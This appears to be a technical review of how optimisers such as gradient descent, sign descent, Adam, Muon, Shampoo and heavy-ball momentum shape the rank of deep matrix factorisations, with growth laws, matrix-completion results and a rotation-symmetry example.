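With gradient descent, the strong mode reaches half its target long before the weak one. At depth 2, the weak mode has grown only from 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ by the time the strong mode is halfway to its target. With sign descent, the weak mode reaches half its target about three times sooner than the strong one, because both follow the same curve and the weak mode's target is lower. To reach a fixed level such as 0.03, sign descent takes 0.17 for both modes, while gradient descent takes 5.2 for the strong mode and 53 for the weak one.

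The size of the initial weights also has little influence under sign descent. Starting at 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶ roughly doubles gradient descent's times at depth 2, to 13.8 and 127, but changes sign descent's times by only 0.001. As s shrinks, gradient descent's waiting time grows without limit, logarithmically at depth 2 and as a power of 1/s in deeper products, while sign descent's approaches a finite value at every depth. Starting closer to zero therefore can't produce low rank with sign descent, although it was the most effective way to do so with gradient descent at depth 2.

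Singh proves a version of this contrast for two balanced, aligned modes at depth 2. When gradient descent has almost fitted the stronger mode, the weaker one is still close to zero, and smaller initial values leave it even closer. If both modes grow at equal rates, the weaker one is already fully fitted by then, regardless of the initial values.

This has a large effect on the rank of the matrix during training. Sabanayagam and Lucey's experiments use a 16×16 target with an effective rank of 6.6 and eight nonzero singular values, running from 1 down to 0.12. If all eight modes start at 0.001 at depth 2, then when the strongest reaches 0.5, the laws give an effective rank of 2.8 for gradient descent and 7.3 for sign descent. Sign descent exceeds the target's effective rank because its three strongest modes grow to equal size, while the weakest have already reached their final values.

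Their numerical runs, at depths 2, 4 and 8, are consistent with this. Gradient descent learned the modes one after another, Muon raised them almost together until each hit its target, and Adam fell in between. The runs start from balanced, aligned factors, so they confirm that the algebra still holds for small finite steps but don't show that ordinary training meets the assumptions.

The assumption of equal strengths matters less than it seems to. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) studies products of diagonal matrices, where each mode is a product of L numbers that can differ. For two factors a and b, gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, and sign descent keeps |a| − |b| constant. When the constant difference is zero, the growth exponents are the same as in the table of laws, 2 − 2/L for gradient descent and 1 − 1/L for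 sign descent.

Unequal factors also show why gradient descent gets stuck near zero, where a product of factors has a saddle point, a place where the gradient vanishes although the loss can still fall. Suppose one of three factors is 0, the other two are 0.01, and the push on the product is 1. Gradient descent then moves the product at a speed of 10⁻⁸, because the two small factors shrink both the gradient of the zero factor and the effect of that factor's movement on the product. Sign descent uses only the gradient's sign, so the small factors shrink only the second effect and the product moves at 10⁻⁴. In an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues with 100 unknown coefficients and 300 data points, sign descent on a depth-3 product escaped the saddle and reached the minimum far sooner than gradient descent with a small learning rate. The minimum was unique, so this result is only about speed.

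### Settling at the target and clearing away the rest

With gradient descent, the gap to the target shrinks exponentially at rate L·μ^(2−2/L). At depth 2 the rate is 2 for the mode with μ = 1 and 0.2 for the mode with μ = 0.1, so weak modes start late and also finish slowly. Sign descent closes the last of the gap at nearly constant speed and reaches the target in a finite time. At depth 2 that time is √μ − √s, which is 1.00 for the first mode and 0.32 for the second.

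The usual account of low-rank bias fails when modes decay. Under gradient descent at depth 2, a mode that starts at 0.2 and has no counterpart in the target shrinks according to dσ/dt = −2σ², so it needs about 500 units of time to reach 0.001 and 500,000 to reach 10⁻⁶. It never reaches zero, and at greater depth it eventually decays even more slowly. Sign descent removes the mode completely at time √0.2 ≈ 0.45.

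Gradient descent keeps the rank low by holding back new modes, but it is poor at removing modes that are already there. Sign descent and Muon grow weak modes early, but they also remove unsupported modes in finite time. Sabanayagam and Lucey conclude that no single ranking of optimisers by strength of low-rank bias can describe their results.

The initial scale determines which of these effects matters more. Suppose the target has one mode, with μ = 1, and that mode and an unsupported one both start at 0.2. At depth 2, gradient descent brings the supported mode to 99% of its target at time 3.0, when the unsupported one is still at 0.09. Under sign descent, the supported mode reaches its target at time 0.55, after the unsupported one has disappeared, so the matrix has rank exactly 1. If all modes start at 10⁻⁶, the unsupported ones are negligible under either optimiser. Gradient descent then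 has the lower rank for most of training, provided the target also has weak modes, whose growth it delays.

The exact zero depends on infinitely small steps. With a finite learning rate η, sign descent changes each factor by η at every step, so it jumps back and forth over zero. At depth 2 this leaves a residue of at most about η² in the mode, or 10⁻⁶ for η = 0.001, which is small but would still count towards exact rank.

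### Epsilon moves Adam between the two laws

Adam without averaging has the growth speed L·σ^(1−1/L) multiplied by |h|/(|h| + ε). The time it takes to cover a short distance is one over the speed, and one over that fraction is 1 + ε/|h|. The 1 contributes exactly the time sign descent would take. The ε/|h| contributes ε times what gradient descent would take. Adding up the whole route gives

Adam's time = sign descent's time + ε × gradient descent's time.

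The identity holds for all three phases. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the value Kingma and Ba suggest, the extra term for the two modes that start at 10⁻⁶ is less than a millionth at depth 2, and Adam's times match those of sign descent. With ε = 0.02, Adam's times become 0.84 for the strong mode and 1.37 for the weak one, so the strong mode is first again. In this example, the order switches at ε ≈ 0.0095.

A mode behaves as it would under gradient descent while its gradient is well below ε, and as it would under sign descent while its gradient is well above ε. Early in training at depth 2, the mode switches between the two when its strength reaches roughly (ε/μ)². For μ = 1, that strength is 10⁻¹⁶ when ε = 10⁻⁸, far below any usual starting value, and 0.0004 when ε = 0.02. The weak mode never switches at ε = 0.02 because its gradient peaks at 0.012.

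Sabanayagam and Lucey set ε to 0.02 in their Adam experiments, two million times the standard 10⁻⁸. Their Adam curves therefore fall between those of gradient descent and sign descent by design, and a run at the default would look more like Muon's in the aligned setting. But the effect of ε depends on its size relative to the gradient. Averaging the loss over the entries of a 100×100 matrix instead of summing divides it by 10,000, which has the same effect on the formula as multiplying ε by 10,000. Two experiments that both use Adam with ε = 10⁻⁸ may thus be in different regimes.

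Any positive ε also restores some of gradient descent's slowness at the extremes. At ε = 10⁻⁸, an unsupported mode that starts at 0.2 falls to 10⁻⁶ in 0.45 units of time, but it takes 5.4 units to reach 10⁻⁹ and about 5,000 to reach 10⁻¹². If ε is fixed and the initial values shrink towards zero, the delay in birth also eventually returns. At depth 3 and ε = 10⁻⁸, it would add one unit of time for a mode that starts at 10⁻²⁴. This matters little in practice, but Adam may behave like gradient descent in a theorem about vanishing initialisation with fixed ε, while ordinary runs look like sign descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reports a related split in classification, where ε again helps to determine when Adam passes from one behaviour to the other.

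### Accumulated gradients: Shampoo, and probably Adagrad

For each factor with gradient matrix H, Shampoo keeps running sums of HHᵀ and HᵀH. It multiplies the gradient on the left by the inverse fourth root of the first sum and on the right by the inverse fourth root of the second. In the aligned setting, these combine into an inverse square root, so a mode with gradient h has the update h/d, where d² is a small starting constant λ plus the running sum of h².

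The history looks as if it should make the equation hard to solve. But d rises at rate h²/(2d), and dividing this by the growth rate of σ cancels nearly everything:

rate of change of d with respect to σ = (μ − σ) / (2L).

The denominator thus depends only on how far the mode has travelled, however long it took. Starting from d₀ = √λ, it equals

d = d₀ + [μ(σ − s) − (σ² − s²)/2] / (2L).

While the mode has barely moved, d stays near d₀ and the mode follows the gradient descent law, sped up by a constant factor 1/d₀. Once the history dominates, and while σ is still far below μ, d is close to μσ/(2L). The target strength then cancels, leaving

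dσ/dt ≈ 2L²·σ^(1−2/L).

At depth 2, this speed is a constant 8 for every mode. Growth is therefore selective at first and uniform across modes later, and λ determines when this changes.

At depth 2 with λ = 10⁻⁶, the value in Sabanayagam and Lucey's experiments, and with both modes starting at 10⁻⁶, the weak mode (μ = 0.1) reaches half its target at time 0.065, slightly before the strong mode (μ = 1) at 0.081. Raising λ to 10⁻⁴ puts the strong mode clearly ahead, at 0.14 against 0.58 for the weak mode. The strong mode is also clearly ahead at depth 3 with λ = 10⁻⁶, at 0.16 against 0.99.

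The accumulated history has the opposite effect on decay, because d never falls. The unsupported mode that starts at 0.2 needs 3 units of time to reach 0.001 and 3,000 to reach 10⁻⁶, and it never vanishes. A mode that has received large gradients has a larger d, so it is harder to remove. When history dominates at depth 2, a mode closes the gap at a rate of about 16/μ, so the order of settling reverses and the strongest modes finish last.

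Sabanayagam and Lucey do not analyse Adagrad, but their algebra probably covers it in one special case. Like Shampoo, the version of Adagrad that Gunasekar and colleagues study keeps a sum that never decays, but it keeps a separate sum of squared gradients for each parameter. If every factor is a diagonal matrix, each mode has exactly one parameter in each factor, and the square root of that parameter's sum corresponds to Shampoo's d. This suggests that Adagrad on aligned, diagonal factors would suppress weak modes briefly, then let them catch up at a speed that does not depend on the target, and would remove unsupported modes slowly. How long the suppression lasts would depend on the accumulator's initial value.

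If the accumulator starts at zero, there may be no suppression. Adagrad's first step then has size η for every parameter with a nonzero gradient. At η = 0.01, a factor strength of 0.001 grows to 0.011, and at depth 2 the mode grows from 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ in one step, which an analysis with infinitely small steps cannot capture. Sabanayagam and Lucey do not test this experimentally. The inference also does not extend to RMSProp or Adam because, as they point out, the cancellation that removes d requires a sum that does not decay.

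### How far the laws reach

When every entry of M is known, all optimisers that converge end at M, so the laws for birth, settling and decay describe only the route there, as Sabanayagam and Lucey state. In their fully observed runs, the effective and stable ranks differed widely between optimisers midway through training but agreed at the end.

They also ran one experiment in which the data do not determine the solution. They trained a product of four 64×64 matrices to reproduce a rank-8 map from only 32 input vectors, with random singular directions and no alignment. Much as in the aligned theory, gradient descent raised the singular values at well-separated times, Adam shortened the gaps between those times, and Muon raised the values more or less together. Yet the final singular values were nearly identical across optimisers.

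This result does not prove that the optimiser has no effect on the final rank. The experiment uses one random dataset and one initialisation, and Adam again has ε = 0.02. The task also leaves little freedom, because each input comes with its complete output vector, so the data determine how the matrix acts on any combination of the 32 inputs. For gradient descent and Muon, updates to the first factor stay within the span of those inputs, and that factor keeps its small initial values in all other directions. Matrix sensing leaves more freedom, and there Singh found that Adam and gradient descent ended at clearly different matrices.

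The alignment assumption is a more serious limit for Adam and sign descent than for the other optimisers. Gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo preserve alignment in any set of singular directions. Sign descent and Adam act on individual entries, so they need the singular directions to coincide with the parameters' own coordinates. In practice, this means the factors must be diagonal, up to reordering and changes of sign. For example, a gradient matrix with 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 4 and 2. Its entrywise sign is the identity, so both modes receive equal updates. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) from the background section has the same singular values, but Adam's first step changes only one of its modes. Randomly initialised factors are never diagonal, and nothing in ordinary data lines up the target's singular directions with the axes. The laws are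 therefore exact for Adam in a case that almost never occurs in training.

Two more simplifications matter less for the order in which modes appear. Random batches add noise to the gradient, but in the runs of *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), SGD still learned the modes in stages, though each stage took longer. Momentum and Adam's fading averages are harder to dismiss, because with them the equation for a single mode is no longer self-contained, and Sabanayagam and Lucey leave them out. Adam's average of squared gradients with β₂ = 0.999 reflects roughly the last thousand steps, so after a period of large gradients it would probably shrink an unsupported mode more slowly than the sign-descent law predicts.

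The laws suggest why the choice of optimiser could change the final solution when entries are missing. Gradient descent's low rank in that case depends on the weaker modes still being tiny when the loss reaches zero. Sign descent instead grows every mode with a nonzero gradient at the same speed from the start. By the time the strong modes fit the known entries, any other mode that received even a small gradient may have grown too, and once the loss is zero there is no gradient left to shrink it.

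## Matrix completion with five optimisers, and the part played by momentum

If the growth laws also hold when entries are missing, sign-like optimisers should reach higher-rank solutions than gradient descent. *Combining Explicit and Implicit Regularization for Efficient Learning in Deep Networks* (Zhao, 2022) appears to be the first direct comparison of gradient descent, Adagrad, Adamax, Adam and RMSProp on the same completion task.

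Each target is a random 100×100 matrix of rank 5. The optimisers train on 2,000 of its 10,000 entries, about twice the matrix's 975 degrees of freedom. Zhao copied the set-up of Arora and colleagues and used their learning rate of 10⁻³ for every optimiser. Zhao left the other settings at PyTorch's defaults and stopped each run when the training loss fell below 10⁻⁷ or after 500,000 steps. Adamax is a variant of Adam that divides by a slowly decaying maximum of past gradient sizes instead of the square root of their average square.

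The results below are without any penalty. The error is the mean squared error.

| Optimiser | Error, depth 1 | Effective rank, depth 1 | Error, depth 3 | Effective rank, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 72 | 0.00001 | 5 |
| Adagrad | 0.80 | 70 | 0.004 | 6 |
| Adamax | 0.81 | 72 | 0.01 | 7 |
| Adam | 1.00 | 79 | 0.04 | 6 |
| RMSProp | 0.80 | 70 | 0.11 | 14 |

At depth 1 the unknown entries get no gradient, so all five optimisers leave them at their starting values of about 0.001 and fail to recover them. For a given target, every run should therefore end at practically the same matrix, with the known entries fitted and the rest near zero. The spread of errors from 0.80 to 1.00 can't come from the optimisers and perhaps reflects different random targets, so small differences elsewhere in the table may not reflect the optimisers either.

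If the target's entries have a mean square of 1, putting zeros in 80% of the places would give an error of 0.8, and the recovery error is the square root of Zhao's figure. At depth 3, the recovery error is about 0.003 for gradient descent, 0.06 for Adagrad, 0.1 for Adamax, 0.2 for Adam and 0.33 for RMSProp.

Every adaptive method did worse than gradient descent, as the growth laws suggest, but only RMSProp failed to reach a low-rank solution. Adam's solution had an effective rank one above the target's, though its squared error was 4,000 times that of gradient descent. Zhao did not tune the learning rate for each optimiser, but the results were qualitatively the same at rates of 5×10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴, and similar for targets of rank 10.

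Depth matters for Adam too. In Zhao's runs, neither gradient descent nor Adam recovered the target at depth 2, but both did from depth 3 on, Adam after roughly 10⁴ steps and gradient descent after roughly 10⁵. Under Adam, the first and fifth singular values also rose much closer together. The difference in depth probably explains why Adam does so much better here than in Singh's sensing test, which uses depth 2 and in which Adam and RMSProp both recover the target poorly.

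### An equation for Adam that omits momentum

Zhao also derived an approximate equation for the singular values under Adam. It goes as follows.

1. Adam moves each factor by m̂/√v̂, with ε set to zero.
2. Suppose the distribution of the gradients hardly changes over the period that Adam averages. Then m̂ is close to the current gradient G of that factor, and v̂ is close to G² + s², where s² is the variance of the gradient's noise. Both hold entry by entry.
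3. With very small steps, each entry of a factor then moves at speed −G/√(G² + s²).
4. Multiplying each factor's movement by the other factors, and adding up all L contributions, gives the movement of the whole matrix W.

The result is

vec(dW/dt) = −(P₁D₁ + … + P_L·D_L)·vec(∇ℓ(W)).

Here vec writes a matrix as one long column, and Pⱼ is the weighting that factor j contributes under gradient descent. This weighting makes strong modes grow faster. Dⱼ is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1/√(G² + s²) for factor j. Replacing every Dⱼ with the identity gives back gradient descent. The growth rate of a mode is the component of dW/dt along that mode's directions u and v.

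The optimiser's behaviour depends on the noise term s. If s = 0, every entry moves up or down at speed 1, which is sign descent. If s is ten times G, the speed is about G/s, and the entry follows gradient descent with its own learning rate. According to Zhao, the rescaling can either speed up or dampen the usual effect of depth.

This equation relies on several approximations. Writing the Pⱼ in terms of W alone requires balanced factors, and gradient descent preserves that balance but Adam generally does not. Zhao's formula also rescales the gradient before it passes through the other factors, whereas the exact chain rule rescales it afterwards, and the order usually matters. Zhao concedes that the averages can match their expected values only approximately, and only after a warm-up period. The equation is therefore least reliable early in training, which is when the modes emerge.

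Step 2 is the main difficulty for the comparison in the table. It sets m̂ equal to the current gradient, which removes β₁ and with it the difference between Adam and RMSProp. The growth laws of Sabanayagam and Lucey also drop the averaging, so neither theory can explain the effective ranks of 6 and 14.

### A penalty in place of depth

Zhao's main proposal was to get low rank without factorising, by adding an explicit penalty to the loss. The penalty is a small multiple of the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm. This ratio is √r for a matrix with r equal singular values, so it is 1 at rank 1 and 10 for a 100×100 matrix whose singular values are all equal. Multiplying W by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, whereas a plain nuclear-norm penalty also shrinks the modes that belong in the answer.

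For singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the ratio is 8/√22 = 1.71. Differentiating it shows that lowering the ratio means raising every singular value above 22/8 = 2.75 and lowering every one below it. The penalty therefore strengthens the 4 and weakens the other three. (Zhao's printed formula for this gradient divides one term by the squared Frobenius norm where it should divide by the norm itself. This would not affect the experiments if the software computed the gradients automatically.)

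With a penalty weight of 0.05, the same task gave these results.

| Optimiser | Error, depth 1 | Effective rank, depth 1 | Error, depth 3 | Effective rank, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.81 | 67 | 0.51 | 3 |
| Adagrad | 0.58 | 31 | 3×10⁻⁷ | 5 |
| Adamax | 4×10⁻⁷ | 5 | 7×10⁻⁷ | 5 |
| Adam | 4×10⁻⁷ | 5 | 4×10⁻⁷ | 5 |
| RMSProp | 2×10⁻⁴ | 6 | 0.03 | 5 |

With the penalty, Adam and Adamax recover the matrix without factorisation, and more accurately than gradient descent did at depth 3 without the penalty. RMSProp nearly recovers it. Three close relatives of Adam (AdamW, NAdam and RAdam) reach rank 5 at depth 1 with an error of about 10⁻³. Gradient descent hardly improves at depth 1, and at depth 3 the penalty makes it worse, producing a matrix with too low a rank and a large error.

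Zhao attributes the contrast to an interaction between the penalty and each optimiser's own bias. At depth 1, a rough calculation suggests a simpler explanation, that the optimisers move the unknown entries at different speeds. Only the penalty moves these entries. Once the known entries fit, W has a Frobenius norm of about 45, and the penalty's gradient on an unknown entry is around 10⁻⁴. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, gradient descent can move the entry by only about 0.06 in 500,000 steps, but the entry typically needs to move by about 1. Adam divides the gradient by its recent size, so it can move the entry by up to 0.001 per step and cover that distance in a few thousand steps.

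The same reasoning probably explains Adagrad's result. The penalty's gradient is inversely proportional to the size of W, so it is hundreds of times larger at the start, when W is near zero, than at the end. Adagrad's sum of squared gradients never decays, so those early gradients keep its later steps small. Zhao reports that AMSGrad, a version of Adam whose denominator cannot shrink, also failed at depth 1, with an error of 0.83 and a rank of 29.

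The type of penalty also matters. With the nuclear norm alone, Adam at depth 1 reached an effective rank of 6 but an error of 0.36. With Zhao's ratio, it outperformed the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, gradient descent at depth 3 and two standard completion algorithms (SoftImpute and OptSpace), by at least a factor of ten when few entries were known.

The real-data test used MovieLens, a set of film ratings that Gunasekar and colleagues had also used to test their factorisation. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and the full matrix has high rank, so a low-rank bias is not guaranteed to help. Zhao trained on 90% of the ratings and measured the root-mean-square error on the rest. A depth-1 model with a bias term had an error of 2.81 with gradient descent, with or without the penalty, 1.84 with Adam alone, and 0.915 with Adam and the penalty. For a standard model that gives each user and film its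 own vector, adding the penalty to Adam reduced the error from 1.28 to 0.906. Specialised recommender systems had errors between 0.883 and 0.958 on the same split.

The result is impressive for such a simple model when compared with specialised systems, but the comparison with the unpenalised versions is less informative. Adam alone did worse than always guessing the average rating, which gives an error of about 1.1. Zhao also seems to have picked the penalty weight and learning rate by their test error, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should.

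### Averaging before dividing

In the runs without a penalty, Adam's effective rank was 6 and RMSProp's was 14. The two optimisers use nearly the same normalisation, and the obvious difference is Adam's average of past gradients. Ravi and Sridhar, in *Pre-Normalization Momentum Governs Optimizer-Induced Rank Bias* (ICML 2026), argue that this average keeps Adam's solutions low-rank. In their account, normalising makes adaptive methods prone to growth in directions that should have stayed near zero, and averaging the gradients before normalising counteracts this.

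The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose the gradient in a weak direction is pure noise, independent from step to step, with variance s². Adam's average gives weight (1 − β₁)β₁ᵏ to the gradient from k steps ago. The variance of the average is the sum of the squared weights times s²,

(1 − β₁)²·(1 + β₁² + β₁⁴ + …)·s² = s²·(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁).

At β₁ = 0.9 the variance is 0.053·s², so the standard deviation falls to about 0.23 of its original value. It falls to about 0.42 at β₁ = 0.7 and 0.58 at β₁ = 0.5.

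Ravi and Sridhar back the argument with ablations, which change one component at a time. Adam without β₁ no longer recovered low-rank solutions, and moving the momentum to after the normalisation did not restore them. When they varied β₁, stable recovery appeared only from about 0.7 upwards, with a sharp transition. They also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a small language model, and found that the ratio between the sizes of RMSProp's and AdamW's updates was close to what the formula predicts. That supports the noise calculation in a real network, but it doesn't show that the rank differs.

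The ablations are stronger evidence than the formula, which by itself leaves the main findings unexplained. The formula does not account for the order of normalisation and averaging. If v hardly changes from step to step, dividing by √v before averaging gives almost the same result as dividing afterwards, but the order matters when v changes quickly. In Hinton's example, a weight receives nine gradients of +0.1 and one of −0.9. Averaging the gradients first gives zero, so the weight does not move. Taking the signs first and then averaging moves it by (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 of a full step. The failure of momentum after normalisation therefore suggests that the denominators change a good deal during these runs, or that the gradients are far from the steady noise the formula assumes.

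The formula also describes the variance of a single step, not of the total movement. Momentum spreads each gradient over the following steps, with weights that add up to 1. If the noise were independent and the denominator steady, Adam's total movement over a thousand steps would therefore be about the same with β₁ = 0.9 as with β₁ = 0, even though each step would be smaller. Some feedback must therefore be involved, for instance a weak mode that grows slightly and then responds more strongly to the next push because it is larger. Feedback of this kind could also produce a sharp threshold, which a smooth formula in β₁ would not.

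*Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (Patitucci and Mokhtari, 2026) seems to point the other way. It proves that applying momentum after normalisation gives the next update a smaller variance, conditional on the training so far. In Adam, the newest gradient also enters the denominator, which rescales all the accumulated momentum, so one noisy gradient can disturb the entire step. Applying momentum last avoids this. But the paper's optimiser normalises by an estimate of the gradient's uncertainty, not by RMSProp's average squared gradient, and the theorem concerns variance, not rank. Lower variance in the next step evidently isn't enough to keep weak modes small.

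In Zhao's experiments, two methods without momentum did well at depth 3. Adagrad reached an effective rank of 6 with a tenth of Adam's error, and Adadelta reached rank 5 with an error of 0.005. Applying momentum before normalisation may be what lets Adam reach low rank, but optimisers that rescale each parameter can also do so without momentum. Adagrad probably does so because its steps shrink. After t gradients of equal size it moves by η/√t, so by step 10,000 it moves a hundredth as far as at the start, and noise in weak directions has little chance to add up.

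RMSProp may have had another disadvantage in those runs. With PyTorch's defaults, v starts at zero and the first squared gradient is multiplied by 0.01, so the first step has size η·|g|/√(0.01·g²) = 10η. Adam corrects for the zero start, so its first step has size η. At η = 10⁻³ and starting weights of 10⁻³, RMSProp's first step is ten times as large as a typical weight. If the gradients keep their sign for the first ten steps, each weight moves by about 0.05 under RMSProp and 0.01 under Adam.

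Because a small start holds weak modes back early on, this could explain part of the gap between 6 and 14. It can't easily explain the ablation. Setting β₁ to zero in Adam leaves the bias correction in place, and Ravi and Sridhar report that recovery still failed.

### Heavy-ball momentum on its own

Without normalisation, momentum has a much weaker effect. When steps are small, the average in heavy-ball momentum is about 1/(1 − β) times the current gradient, so heavy-ball follows the path of gradient descent 1/(1 − β) times as fast. Singh proves that conclusions about the path and end point of gradient flow carry over to momentum in this limit. In linear classification, heavy-ball also converges to the same maximum-margin solution as gradient descent.

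Any effect on rank must therefore come from finite steps. Papazov, Pesme and Flammarion (2024), in *Leveraging Continuous Time to Understand Momentum When Training Diagonal Linear Networks*, model momentum as a differential equation with an inertia term,

λ·w″ + w′ + ∇F(w) = 0, with λ = η/(1 − β)²,

where F is the loss and the primes are derivatives with respect to time. A single number, λ, fixes the path. A learning rate of 0.001 with β = 0.9 gives λ = 0.1, and so does 0.004 with β = 0.8, which follows the same path twice as fast. As λ goes to zero, the inertia term disappears and gradient flow remains.

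In a depth-1 linear model, even a large λ does not change the solution if the run starts with zero velocity. Inertia matters in a diagonal linear network, where each coefficient is a product θ = u·v of two trained numbers. Such a network is a depth-2 factorisation of a diagonal matrix whose singular values are the absolute values of the coefficients, so a sparse solution (one with few nonzero coefficients) is a low-rank matrix.

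Gradient flow keeps the imbalance Δ = |u² − v²| of each coefficient constant. For a run that starts near zero, Δ almost completely determines the solution. When Δ is small, gradient flow finds nearly the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse. When Δ is large, it finds nearly the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, which tends not to be sparse.

Momentum changes Δ. Papazov and colleagues prove that if Δ never reaches zero during training, its final value is

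Δ(end) = Δ(start)·exp(−λ·K),

where K is a positive number that adds up the squared relative rates of change of u + v and u − v over the whole run. Momentum therefore makes the factors more balanced and the solution sparser, as a smaller starting scale would have done. In their experiments the end point was within 1% of where gradient flow would have gone from a start with the smaller imbalance.

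In the experiments, on 20 data points with 30 coefficients of which 5 are nonzero, the test error fell below that of gradient flow as λ grew, reached a minimum and then rose again as the solutions became less sparse. The theorem doesn't cover the best λ, because the imbalance reaches zero during training. The proof that Δ stays positive needs a very small λ, around 2×10⁻⁵ for data like this, while common settings give values thousands of times larger. The benefit was modest, and it was clear only when the inputs had a nonzero mean.

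Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent*, analyse the effect of finite step size using a modified loss. Gradient descent with learning rate η follows the gradient flow of E + (η/4)·‖∇E‖² more closely than that of the loss E. The added term is in effect a small penalty on steep regions. For heavy-ball momentum, its coefficient becomes η(1 + β)/(4(1 − β)²). At equal effective learning rates, where η/(1 − β) for momentum equals η for gradient descent, the penalty is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times stronger under momentum, which is 3 times at β = 0.5 and 19 times at β = 0.9.

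The simplest test by Ghosh and colleagues fits one number with a product w₁w₂, starting from (2.8, 3.4). All the exact solutions lie on a curve. With the effective learning rate fixed at 0.01, they raised β from 0 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and each increase led to a point on the curve with a smaller norm, nearer to w₁ = w₂, so momentum again balanced the factors. The product is the same everywhere on the curve, so momentum changed the factors here but not the function they compute. Papazov and colleagues also point out that the approximation holds for a fixed stretch of training and can't identify the final solution.

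To this order of accuracy, heavy-ball momentum follows the same path as gradient descent with the larger learning rate η(1 + β)/(1 − β)², which is 190η at β = 0.9. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the expansion to any order in *Heavy-Ball Momentum Method in Continuous Time and Discretization Error Analysis*, and the match fails from the next order on. At β = 0.9, one correction term is about three times as large as it would be for gradient descent with that larger learning rate. They also give an example in which gradient descent and heavy-ball momentum end at different points, which the small-step limit would rule out.

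For gradient descent on factorised matrices, changing the step size within the stable range had little visible effect on rank. This suggests that momentum also has a small effect, although a factor of 190 can take the learning rate well outside the tested range.

Momentum raises the rank of the individual updates. According to *Bi-Phase Training* (2026), with batches of B examples each gradient of a weight matrix has rank at most B, while an average of gradients over t steps can have rank up to tB. This has little effect on the rank of the solution, because heavy-ball momentum only re-weights gradients that plain SGD would also add up, and their sum can have the same rank either way.

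Adam's division by √v is different because it can create directions that no gradient contained. The entrywise square root of a nonnegative rank-one matrix still has rank one, since the root of aᵢbⱼ is √aᵢ·√bⱼ. This contradicts the paper's claim that the root can turn even a rank-one matrix into one of full rank. But v is an average over many squared gradients, and the root of a sum of several rank-one matrices generally has full rank.

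The only measurement of heavy-ball momentum on Zhao's completion task is hard to reconcile with momentum having a small effect. At depth 3 without a penalty, it gave an error of 0.07 and an effective rank of 4, against 10⁻⁵ and 5 for plain gradient descent. The weakest mode of a random rank-5 target carries roughly a tenth of the target's squared size, so the run appears to have recovered four modes and missed the fifth. It is unclear whether momentum caused this, because Zhao says only that the coefficient was PyTorch's default, which is zero and would make the method plain gradient descent.

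## Rotating the factors: why Adam's solution depends on the coordinates

Adam gives every entry of every factor its own step size, so its result can depend on how the factors are written. Take a depth-2 model W = UVᵀ and an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a rotation that may also include a reflection. Replace U with UQ and V with VQ. The product becomes

(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ,

since QQᵀ is the identity. The two pairs of factors make the same predictions and have the same loss, so nothing in the data favours one over the other. Singh sorts optimisers by whether they train both pairs to the same W.

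### What a rotation does to an update

Let R be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. By the chain rule, the gradient for U is RV and the gradient for V is RᵀU. Rotating the factors does not change W or R, so the gradient for U becomes R(VQ) = (RV)Q. The gradients therefore rotate in the same way as the factors. Two runs that start from rotated copies of the same factors remain rotated copies if the optimiser turns the gradient GQ into the update ZQ whenever it turns G into Z.

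When the gradients are rotated, gradient descent's update rotates with them because it only multiplies the gradient by −η. Momentum's update does too, because a weighted sum of rotated gradients is the rotated sum. Scalar-Adam keeps Adam's averaged gradient but replaces the separate scales with a single number, a running average of the mean squared gradient entry over both factors. Rotation doesn't change that mean, because it is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of entries, and rotation preserves the norm.

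Muon's update also rotates with the factors. If the momentum matrix is M = AΣBᵀ, then MQ = AΣ(QᵀB)ᵀ has the same singular values, and setting them to 1 gives ABᵀQ, the old update times Q. The Newton–Schulz approximation has the same property after any number of iterations. So does Shampoo. Its running sum of GGᵀ doesn't change, its running sum R of GᵀG becomes QᵀRQ, and the extra rotations cancel to give the old update times Q.

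Adam's steps depend on the coordinates because it squares gradient entries one at a time. Suppose one row of the gradient is (5, 0). With ε = 0, Adam's first step in that row is proportional to (1, 0), with length η. If the factors are rotated so that the row becomes (3, 4), which has the same length, the rotated step would be η(0.6, 0.8). Adam instead takes a step of η(1, 1), which is 41% longer and points in a different direction. RMSProp and signSGD have the same problem, as does Lion, which uses the sign of a momentum average. Adafactor's steps also depend on the coordinates, because it saves memory by estimating each entry's scale from row and column totals, and the column totals change under rotation.

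Adam commutes with rotations that only reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) reaches nearly the same condition and notes that attention heads in transformers also have this rotation symmetry.

### A 2×2 example

The target is the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Every entry is known, and the loss is half the squared distance to the target. The first run starts from U = V = 0.1·I, so W = 0.01·I, and takes one step with η = 0.1. The second run is the same but starts with both factors rotated by 45 degrees. The table gives the two singular values of W after the step in each run (ε = 0 for Adam).

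| Optimiser | Original start | Rotated start |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.020 and 0.014 | 0.020 and 0.014 |
| Scalar-Adam | 0.078 and 0.036 | 0.078 and 0.036 |
| Muon | 0.040 and 0.040 | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Adam | 0.090 and 0.010 | 0.058 and 0.058 |

In the original coordinates, every entry of both gradients is negative, so Adam adds 0.1 to every entry of U and V. This mostly strengthens the stronger mode, and W has an effective rank of 1.38. The rotation happens to put each mode in its own column, where Adam grows both equally, as sign descent does in the aligned setting of Sabanayagam and Lucey. W then has an effective rank of 2.

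The example also shows that respecting the symmetry does not guarantee a low-rank solution. Muon reaches the same solution from both starting points, and that solution is as far from low rank as possible.

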